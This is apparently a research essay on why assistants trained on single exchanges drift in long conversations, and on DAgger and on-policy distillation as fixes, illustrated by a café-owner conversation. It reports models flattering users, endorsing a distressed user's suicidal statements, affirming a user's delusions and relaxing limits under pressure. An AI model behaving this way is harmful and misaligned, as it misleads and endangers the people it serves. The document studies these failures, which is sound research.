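Developers often check a fine-tuned model by measuring its perplexity on examples kept out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each token, so a lower value means the model predicts the examples better. Arora and colleagues explain that perplexity reflects the average error in contexts the expert wrote, not the extra errors that occur when a model continues from its own mistakes.

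Perplexity measured on single exchanges covers only situations like the first row of the table. Two assistants could give the same probabilities to every opening reply, and so have the same perplexity, while one flatters the user 12% of the time after a slip and the other 60%. Longer examples written by a candid expert would add situations like the second row, but not the third or fourth, because the expert never flatters.

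The same log-probabilities become useful if we measure them after both kinds of history. We can take one candid reply about the milk and compute the probability the assistant assigns to it after nine candid replies, and again after eight candid replies and one flattering one. If the probability is sharply lower in the second case, the slip has made that reply less likely. This takes much less work than grading hundreds of replies, but it can mislead, because the assistant might still give the same warning in different words.

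## What happens to a model's character in long conversations?

Measurements show that models often drift from their usual character in long conversations, but how far they drift seems to depend more on what the user talks about than on how long the conversation lasts. The effect of the models' own earlier mistakes is less clear, because researchers usually let the conversations run freely instead of planting or removing mistakes.

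### Eight rounds with a system prompt

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that chatbots drift from their instructions within eight rounds, where a round is one message from each side. They studied instructions in a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation. Two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other, each with its own system prompt. For example, the tested copy might have an instruction to reply in French, while the copy playing the user had an instruction to sound joyful. The 100 system prompts covered character, language, format and facts to remember.

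After each conversation, Li and colleagues went back to every round and replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the new answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, the average score fell gradually over the rounds. The tested copy also began to follow the instruction given to the copy simulating the user. Li and colleagues repeated the test without giving the simulated user an instruction, and concluded that the simulated user's instruction had not caused the drift.

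The results therefore get worse as the conversation gets longer, although eight rounds are too few to show whether the decline would level off. The experiment also doesn't separate the possible causes. If the French speaker slips into English in round 3, any later slips could be due to its own English in the transcript or to its partner's.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention decay. To write each token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which controls how much that token affects the result. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the transcript means less on the rest. Let $\pi(t)$ be the total weight on the system prompt when the model writes token $t$. If the model spread its attention evenly, this would be

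$$\pi(t) = \frac{|s|}{t}$$

where $|s|$ is the length of the system prompt in tokens. A 100-token prompt would receive 50% of the attention at token 200 and 5% at token 2,000.

The measured share instead stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues tracked it over 12 conversations in one attention head (a unit that computes these weights) of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. They explain the pattern with a simplified network. In this network, the internal representation of each token the model writes is a mixture of representations already in the transcript, so it stays in the same narrow region as those of the system prompt. The representations of the user's words can fall outside that region and widen it.

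This shows that attention and instruction-following fell together, but Li and colleagues call the causal link a hypothesis. Based on it, they developed split-softmax, which replaces $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where k is between 0 and 1. With $k$ at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its system prompt better but scored somewhat lower on a general-knowledge test. However, extra attention might strengthen an instruction even if lost attention had not caused the drift. Split-softmax also beat repeating the system prompt in the early rounds but did worse than repetition in the late ones. If lost attention were the whole cause, we would expect split-softmax to help most in the late rounds, where the loss is greatest.

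A character that comes from training can't fade in quite this way. It is in the model's weights, which the model uses for every token it writes, so it isn't held in transcript tokens that could lose attention. It could still depend on cues in the transcript, like the traits that Su and colleagues tied to a trigger phrase. The French speaker's drift is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that learned candor from examples.

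Li and colleagues also blame training for the drift, because developers trained these chatbots to continue text and answer in single rounds, but users held open-ended conversations with them. This explanation is close to the concern about single-turn examples, but they did not test it. A test would have to compare models trained on conversations of different lengths.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot's default character in *The Assistant Axis*. They gave the models no system prompt, so the kind of attention decay that Li and colleagues describe could not have caused any drift.

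Lu and colleagues measured how far a model was from its usual character using its activations, the long list of numbers that makes up its internal state at each token. They recorded the average activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, while the models played up to 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and again while they answered the same questions without a role. Subtracting the average over all roles from the default average gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position on the axis is how far its activations extend in that direction. In Qwen, transparent and grounded personas were toward the Assistant end, and enigmatic and dramatic ones were toward the other.

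Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behavior. When Lu and colleagues pushed them away from the Assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo.

To measure drift, they had another model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated everything with three different models as the user.

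The tested models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within their usual range. They moved much further toward the other end of the axis in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users. Length alone doesn't explain the drift, because conversations with the same maximum length had very different results.

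### Does the latest message decide?

Lu and colleagues then asked what determines a model's position on each turn. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The predictions explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the position had changed since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest user message, and less on where the model was before.

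Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models near the Assistant end. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability, demanded that the model describe its inner experience or asked for a particular literary voice moved them away from it. In one example, a user describes their hands shaking during a pottery class.

These results suggest that drift follows the user more than it feeds on the model's own errors, but the two percentages can't settle the matter. Suppose that the position $p_t$ on turn $t$ depends on the previous position and on the pull $m_t$ of the latest message:

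$$p_t = \rho\, p_{t-1} + b\, m_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the pull and $\rho$ is the share of the previous position that carries over. Suppose messages explain 65% of the variation in position, the middle of the reported range. The latest message would then explain about 10% of the change if nothing carries over ($\rho = 0$) and the pulls of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55. It would also explain about 10% if half of the previous position carries over ($\rho = 0.5$) and the correlation is 0.75. Both cases are plausible because successive messages in a conversation usually resemble each other.

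The kind of conversation also explains part of the result. A message about a software bug almost certainly comes from a coding conversation, where the model is near the Assistant end anyway. And Lu and colleagues point out that a user's latest message is partly a response to the assistant. If the assistant becomes more intimate and the user replies in kind, an effect of the assistant's own words will look like an effect of the user's message.

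One of their case studies gives more direct evidence of the user's influence. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position moved far from the Assistant end. Questions about the character's background moved it further away, while ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought it back. After enough ordinary questions, Qwen was within its usual range and refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of its attempts, although it had consistently given unethical information earlier. Qwen partly recovered even though its own bad replies were still in the transcript, but this is only one conversation.

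### Holding a model near the Assistant end

To test whether a model's position on the axis affects its behavior, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. These correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

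They also developed activation capping, which prevents the position from falling below a set level $\tau$. If $h$ is the activation at some layer of the network and $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position. If $\tau$ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3 units along the axis. If the position is already 12, nothing changes. Applying this at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering their overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

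The 60% figure comes from prompts that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona, not from natural drift. For natural drift, Lu and colleagues report individual conversations instead. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first but later assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In another, Llama became a distressed user's companion and eventually endorsed the user's suicidal statements. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on, Qwen continued to hedge, and Llama recognized the distress and encouraged contact with other people.

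Capping was on throughout the conversation, so it also changed the earlier replies in the transcript. The late replies may therefore be better partly because they follow better earlier ones. Replaying the conversation with capping starting only at the last turn would show how much of the improvement comes from the earlier replies.

The study's main limitation for the question about single-turn examples is that all three models had already gone through full post-training. Lu and colleagues say this may include supervised fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification. Character drifted even after this training, so drift is not unique to behavior cloning, but the study doesn't show whether cloning alone would make it worse. Lu and colleagues also note that their users were simulated and that they tested no frontier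 models or models that reason before answering.

The axis would also miss some of the failures that matter in the café conversation. It measures how much a model resembles its default assistant, and the traits closest to Llama's default include being supportive, generous and diplomatic. An assistant could praise a bad business plan and still closely resemble that default. The café owner's practical questions are the kind that keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis, so the model might stay there for all 40 turns while becoming less and less candid.

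### A plateau after a few turns?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift reaches a stable level instead of growing without limit. They compared the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation. On each turn they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

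Here $q_t(y)$ is the probability the tested model gives to token $y$, and $p_t(y)$ is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it. If the two probabilities are equal for every token, $D_t$ is zero.

Dongre and colleagues used two kinds of task. In one, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while being given new instructions to be more conversational or add a personal anecdote. In the other, the tested models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. Divergence in the customer task stayed within a narrow range from early to late turns. When they restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6–12%. Another model scored how well the customers kept to their profiles and goals, and these scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

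To explain the plateau, they propose that a restoring force pulls divergence back toward an equilibrium. They tested this by fitting a line to the change from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

A negative slope $b$ means high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The estimated equilibrium is $-a/b$, where the expected change is zero. Without reminders, the slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 itself, −1.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and −1.43 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

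But a slope near −1 is what we would get with no restoring force at all. Suppose that $D_t$ is a constant plus fresh random noise on every turn. The next value is then unrelated to the current one, and the slope is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(D_{t+1} - D_t,\; D_t)}{\text{Var}(D_t)} = \frac{0 - \text{Var}(D_t)}{\text{Var}(D_t)} = -1$$

Dice show the same pattern. The roll after a six is usually lower, but nothing pulls the die back toward the middle.

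The slopes are more useful as a measure of carryover, which is $1 + b$. It is about 0.04 for GPT-4.1, −0.05 for the 70-billion-parameter model and −0.43 for the smaller one. Taken at face value, this means that a turn with unusually high divergence did not make the next one high, which is evidence against compounding. But there are too few data points to rely on this result. Dongre and colleagues report rank correlations that are all possible with exactly seven data points, so each line was probably fitted to the seven changes between turns in one averaged eight-turn series. Such a short series makes carryover look smaller than it is, and a true carryover of 0.3 would appear close to zero on average.

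The fits also don't fully support the claim that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller LLaMA model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. The smaller model's slope with reminders was −2.44, which means any distance from the equilibrium would change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so the fitted equation doesn't describe a stable level.

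If GPT-4.1, the reference model, drifts in the same direction as the tested model, the divergence between them can stay flat while both get worse. Divergence also reflects any difference in wording, including harmless ones. Because the tested models were playing customers, the results are weak evidence of how well an assistant keeps its character.

Even a real plateau would not rule out compounding, because the two-state chain also levels off. With a slip rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, about 6% of replies are out of character at turn 10, and that share is still rising toward 9%. A study of eight or ten turns can show that divergence doesn't grow explosively, but it can't reliably locate a plateau that takes 30 turns to reach.

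### Two models in a closed loop

When two models talk to each other, everything they read after the opening comes from a model, so if small biases compound, we would expect to see it most clearly there. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some pairs were copies of the same model, and others were different models.

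Ko and Geiping represented each reply as a point in a space where replies with similar meaning are close together, and adjusted for the topic. The debates started in the same region and gradually separated. Each model moved toward its own area when it talked to a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping call these areas attractor-like basins, by analogy with the states a physical system settles into. Similar areas appeared when they removed the assigned sides, and when they ran selected debates three times, the runs ended in comparable places.

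One of their statistics is weaker evidence than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and its nearest neighbor's by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and treat a value above one as a sign of separation. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of the two models' endpoints and $d$ is the distance between their centers, this score equals

$$1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{d^2}{W_A}$$

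so it can never be below one. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models in their table score less than that. The repeated debates and the differences in style are better evidence that the basins exist.

In debates between different models, the partners usually moved toward each other, but by unequal amounts. Ko and Geiping measured this on a scale where 0 means that a model ended where it would have with a copy of itself, and 1 means that it moved the full distance toward its partner's usual position. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Partners of Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 increased their partners' flattery the most. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's character follows the other speaker, though how far it follows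 seems to vary a lot between models.

Ko and Geiping also had the models rate how much they agreed with the topic after every turn. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of agreement, so a closed loop doesn't necessarily make opinions steadily more extreme. With assigned sides, some models softened their positions, GPT models arguing against a proposal sometimes came to support it, and Grok 4.1 held a strong position throughout.

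Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 finding that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, reached a "spiritual bliss" state in at least 90% of conversations. They moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to almost wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. That would be compounding, but it would need both speakers to take part, so a café owner who asks about milk prices would interrupt it.

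### What developers report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it is the training's influence on the replies that degrades. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not say whether the cause was length, the user's messages or ChatGPT's earlier replies.

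Later that year, The Decoder reported that OpenAI put an updated GPT-5's reliability in longer and more difficult conversations at over 95%. However, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that in chatbots teenagers use for mental health support, good performance on single messages masks failures over several turns. By May 2026, OpenAI had described further updates for cases where signs of risk appear gradually, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

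Anthropic publishes separate results for single messages and whole conversations. The table shows the percentage of safe or appropriate results for recent Claude models on suicide and self-harm. The data come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, with the Claude.ai system prompt |
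|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3 | 60 | 94 |
| Opus 5 | 99.3 | 69 | 90 |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 63 | 90 |
| Fable 5 | 99.3 | 58 | 100 |

The large drop from the first column to the second does not measure drift, because the two columns use different standards. A single message passes if the reply doesn't facilitate harm, while a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, by a more detailed standard. Some decline would therefore occur even if every turn carried the same risk. If the conversations had ten turns and the model passed each turn 99.3% of the time, 93% of them would pass. A pass rate of 60% would imply about 95% per turn, so either the replies in conversations would still be worse or the standard would be stricter. The simulated users also followed written tactics and tried to steer the model gradually toward harm, which makes the later messages harder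 to handle. The margins of error in the second column are 9 to 14 points, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts from its tests of harmful requests and found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic lists sustaining such judgments over a long conversation as an area for improvement. This finding is closer to evidence of drift than the percentages are, because it compares the model with its own earlier replies. The relaxed limits could still result from a user who keeps pushing.

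The last column qualifies Li and colleagues' finding about system prompts. An instruction at the start of the conversation raised Fable 5.1's result from 60% to 94%, so it still had a strong effect later. The models are several generations newer than LLaMA2-chat, and a long safety instruction that agrees with a model's training may keep its effect longer than an arbitrary instruction to speak French.

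An earlier Anthropic post about its Claude 4.5 models describes a test of whether a model can recover from poor replies earlier in a conversation. Anthropic had newer models take over partway through real conversations in which older Claude models had talked with users about mental health struggles, sometimes handling them badly. Anthropic explains that changing direction is harder in this setting because a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 still responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

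The results for sycophancy were much worse. When Anthropic's models continued older conversations in which Claude may have been telling users what they wanted to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet all three scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in conversations they conducted from the start, with another model as the user. A model that rarely becomes sycophantic can evidently still be bad at correcting sycophancy already in the conversation.

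The 10% is not a true recovery rate, because Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations in which the earlier replies were sycophantic, so some may have needed no correction. The differences between the three models are more informative. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasized pushback, which users sometimes found excessive. It says it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 to make the model warmer.

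## How does interactive correction such as DAgger work on language models?

In interactive correction, the student acts on its own, and the expert then shows what to do in the situations the student reached. The standard method is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced to avoid the quadratic growth of errors under behavior cloning.

### The algorithm

DAgger starts like behavior cloning, with a first student trained on recordings of the expert. Each later round has four steps:

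1. The student and the expert take turns acting. In round $i$, the expert acts on each turn with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the student acts.
2. The expert says what it would have done in every state they visited, including those where the student acted.
3. The developer adds these pairs of states and expert actions to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. A new student trains on the whole collection.

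At the end, the developer keeps the student that performed best in testing. The probability $\beta_i$ usually starts at 1 and shrinks. Ross and colleagues found that letting the student act alone from the second round on often worked best.

In a racing game like the one Bagnell described, DAgger added about one lap of data per round. The driver almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the player trained by behavior cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and never showed how to get free. Early players trained with DAgger got stuck too, but the expert's actions for getting free were then added to the training data.

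The gain was smaller in the experiment most like writing text, where a program read handwritten words one letter at a time. DAgger raised the share of letters it read correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%. The only earlier output the program used for each prediction was the previous letter, so errors had little opportunity to compound.

### The no-regret argument

A developer can't know which states a student will visit until after training it. Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, deals with choices of this kind, where the loss becomes known only after the choice. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error rate of policy $\pi$ in the states visited in round $i$, and suppose the student $\hat\pi_i$ acts alone in that round. A training method is called no-regret if, over $N$ rounds,

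$$\frac{\ell_1(\hat\pi_1) + \ldots + \ell_N(\hat\pi_N)}{N} - \epsilon_N \le \gamma_N$$

and $\gamma_N$ shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows. The first term is the students' average error rate, each in its own states. The second, $\epsilon_N$, is the lowest error rate that any single policy achieves on the states from all rounds together.

Training each new student on all the data so far has this property if the loss function is strongly convex. A new student may reach unfamiliar states and do badly there, but those states are then added to the data. As the data grows, each round changes the next student less, so later students reach fewer unfamiliar states. Since the students' average error rate is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$, at least one student has an error rate no higher than this in the states it reaches.

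The bound for recoverable mistakes then applies. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, one of the students satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong reply can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $u$ at 1 and $\epsilon_N$ at 1%, a 40-turn conversation has at most 0.4 extra bad replies plus the constant, while the bound for cloning allows 16.

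However, the two error rates cover different states. Cloning's $\epsilon$ covers only the expert's states, while $\epsilon_N$ includes the awkward ones that students create. If the student can't write a good retraction, $\epsilon_N$ may be much higher. A neural network's loss is also not convex in its parameters, and Foster and colleagues showed that interaction does not always improve the guarantee. So we need experiments to find out whether DAgger helps language models.

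### One round with the candid assistant

Suppose the café assistant, trained on single exchanges, now talks to a user by itself. At turn 9 the user says that the café took nine thousand last month, "so that's nine thousand profit". The assistant replies, "Congratulations, what a fantastic first month!" The expert reads the history through the user's message and writes its own reply: "That's a strong start, but it isn't profit yet. What did rent, wages and stock come to?" The history and the expert's reply become one training example.

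The conversation continues with the assistant's congratulations still in it. At turn 10 the user decides to order a second oven, and the assistant offers to compare models. The expert sees this history and writes: "Before you order it, I need to correct something. I congratulated you on nine thousand in profit, but that was your takings. Let's subtract the costs and see what's left."

Someone writing single exchanges could have written the first example, because the user's message makes sense by itself. The second shows the assistant retracting something it said earlier, which no single exchange can show. In the two-state chain, examples like the first mainly lower the slip rate, and examples like the second raise the recovery rate.

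The new assistant trains on both examples along with the original ones. In the next round, it may handle the profit figure well but play down a problem with the lease at turn 25, and the expert then writes a better reply to the conversation up to that point. This takes a lot of work, because a 40-turn conversation needs 40 expert replies, and a hundred such conversations per round need 4,000.

### Handing over partway through

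Researchers have mostly tested these methods on language models that work as software agents. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer gives two reasons why plain DAgger is awkward for these agents. An expert that supplies one step at a time never finishes the task, so there is no finished program to test. Plain DAgger is also slow, because a model normally reuses its saved computations on earlier text, and repeatedly calling the expert with a fresh history prevents this.

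In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer and his colleagues therefore had the student start each task and handed the task to the expert at a random turn, up to turn 30. The expert then worked until the end. This method is called on-policy expert corrections. They kept only the attempts whose final code passed the task's unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works.

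They first measured covariate shift by running cloned students and their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times each on ten tasks. At every turn, they converted the histories into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how far apart the two groups were. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then rose more slowly.

The table shows results for a student with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. This student had already been trained to imitate 2,000 expert recordings.

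| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert recordings | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected attempts and 961 expert recordings | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected attempts and 2,000 expert recordings | 40.0% |
| Corrected attempts, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
| Corrected attempts, with training on the student's own steps | 31.8% |

The mixture with 961 of each kind solved 15 more problems than pure cloning, using about two-thirds as many examples. The margin is small enough that it could be partly due to chance, but a smaller student model also gained more from corrected attempts than from cloning.

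Masking keeps the student's steps in the history as input but leaves them out of the loss. Without it, the model also trains to repeat the steps it took before the expert stepped in. The café assistant, for example, would train on its own congratulations as if they were a good reply. The last row shows that almost all the benefit disappeared without masking. Masking made no difference for the smaller student, however.

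The repetition filter removed attempts in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Only 3.6% of the attempts met either condition. All of these had passed their unit tests, but leaving them in lowered the result by 3.6 percentage points, so passing the tests doesn't guarantee that an example is worth copying. Masking already excluded the student's steps from the loss, so the harm may have come from experts that continued the student's loops.

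On-policy expert corrections do not have DAgger's guarantee. Only the expert's first step follows a history written entirely by the student. Later steps follow the expert's own work too, so their states are less like the ones the student will reach alone. The researchers also collected the corrections in a single round, but the states the student visits change as it learns from them.

### How long should the expert continue?

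*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares experts that continue for one step, for a few steps or until the end. On command-line tasks, three expert steps scored 7.8 percentage points higher than one step and about the same as continuing to the end. Three steps also scored 5.4 points higher than the best result from cloning, and the estimated cost of running the expert was 83% lower. A single step may be too short to show a whole recovery, while the later steps of a long continuation mostly show the expert dealing with states it created itself.

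The researchers also tested whether it helps to discard continuations in which the expert failed. On two benchmarks, this made no clear difference to accuracy. This is encouraging for character training, where there is no automatic test of success to filter with.

Another way to save money is to call the expert only after the student has failed. This cut the cost of running the expert by 30–42% on those benchmarks with only small changes in accuracy. But if the expert replies only where the assistant was too flattering, the new examples contain only objections, and training on them could make the assistant overcorrect, as could a candor dataset in which every user is wrong. Plain DAgger also collects the expert's replies to histories where the user is right and no correction is needed.

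In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the expert intervene even less. The expert reads the student's failed attempt, replaces only the earliest wrong step, and lets the student continue from there. If the student then succeeds, the corrected attempt becomes training data. This keeps most of the text in the student's style and at its level of ability.

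But replacing the wrong step also deletes it from the history. In the café conversation, the expert would change the congratulations at turn 9 into a candid reply, so the assistant would have nothing to take back. The resulting examples would teach it to make fewer mistakes, but not to recover from them.

### Mixing turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. The student and the expert alternate at random within each software task, and the expert supplies its own action for every state they visit. The expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and the students had 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each of the five rounds covered 512 tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

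| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning successful expert attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The rows differ in training data as well as method. The cloned students trained on 684 successful attempts, whereas each mixing run collected up to 2,560, and reinforcement learning used a smaller set of tasks. Li and colleagues also compared methods at matched amounts of data for the 4B student. On a fixed set of 100 problems, turn-by-turn mixing reached 26%, while cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

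They also measured covariate shift by comparing the student's token probabilities with the expert's on histories the student had produced. For the cloned student, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. With mixing, it stayed near 0.10. Further cloning apparently made the student less like the expert in the states it reached by itself, as we would expect from the theory of covariate shift.

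The student never had much control, though, because the expert's share of turns started at 100% and fell by 20 percentage points per round to a floor of 60%. At that floor, the student has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of taking nine given turns in a row. The original proof requires the expert's share to shrink toward zero, and its estimate of the difference between mixed and student-only histories isn't useful until that share is below $1/T$, or 2.5% for 40 turns. These results support putting some of the student's behavior into the data, but they don't test the no-regret guarantee.

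When training an assistant's character, having the expert write at least 60% of the earlier replies would leave out almost all of the most worrying histories, which are long runs of flattery. The training data would mostly contain isolated slips in otherwise candid conversations.

### Scoring the student's own words

On-policy distillation also trains on histories that the student produced, but the expert gives the probability it would have assigned to each token of the student's text instead of writing a reply. The name comes from *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), although *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) traces the practice of consulting an expert on student-written text to a 2020 method called ImitKD. In one experiment in the 2023 paper, a student outscored an expert of the same size and design on arithmetic problems.

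Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by an AI company that credits DAgger as an inspiration, describes a simple version. The penalty for token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi^*$ the expert. Averaged over the student's own choices, this is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the assistant gave "Congratulations" a probability of 50% and the expert gave it 5%, the penalty is 2.3. If they agreed, it is zero. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely.

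Feedback on every token gives a model much more information than a single mark for the whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. With on-policy distillation, which provides this per-token feedback, they reached 74.4% on a mathematics competition using 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 67.6% using 17,920 hours for reinforcement learning. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

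But in on-policy distillation, the expert can only score what the student writes. If the café assistant almost never takes back an earlier remark, this training can make its flattery less likely but will rarely have a retraction to reward. In DAgger, the expert writes the retraction. A human can do that, but can't give a probability for every token. In a household simulation in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, short expert continuations led to 77.2% success in unfamiliar homes, while on-policy distillation reached at most 72.9% with about 15 times as much computing.

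An expert may also fail to penalize a mistake that follows from an earlier one. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The expert penalized the words that began the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because those words had made it predictable. Similarly, an expert might penalize the assistant's congratulations but not its later advice about ovens.

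Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found a more extreme case, in which the expert gave high probability to repeated tokens after the student fell into a loop. The researchers compared student and expert over several likely tokens at each position, instead of only the one the student chose, which raised average mathematics scores from 36.4 to 41.7. But the original method scored 40.7 once they excluded special formatting tokens, so unreliable guidance after bad histories may explain only a small part of the problem.

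The expert may not be responsible for all the gains, either. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the expert's scores with a fixed penalty on the least likely fifth of the student's tokens. This worked about as well. The result applies to one version of the method, but it matters for training an assistant's character. An assistant that has learned to flatter assigns high probability to flattering words, so a method that mainly suppresses unlikely tokens would not discourage them.

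### From code to character

No unit test can check whether a reply is candid. A developer can ask people or another model to grade it, but a grader may mistake bluntness for candor or miss a polite evasion. The lack of a reliable test is a greater problem for the handover method and for Lyu and colleagues' approach, which both use tests to reject bad corrections, than for plain DAgger. Plain DAgger treats the expert's reply as correct, so it also copies the expert's mistakes.

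Written criticism could replace some of the missing tests. A reviewer might note that the assistant did not question the profit figure, and the expert could read this note before scoring the assistant's reply. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the student may then also learn preferences of the expert that did not come from the feedback. It proposes comparing the expert's predictions before and after reading the feedback to isolate what the feedback changed.

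If the expert is a model, a bad history may influence it too. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 suggest that a model that rarely flatters in its own conversations may still fail to correct flattery that is already there. Such a model could write excellent single exchanges but be a poor expert for DAgger. In the theory, this makes $u$ larger. With a true expert, $u$ is at most 1 if the cost function counts out-of-character replies. But if the model used as the expert has only a 10% chance per turn of returning to character after a slip, one slip can lead to about ten out-of-character replies. The linear bound for 40 turns then rises from 0.4 bad replies to 4.

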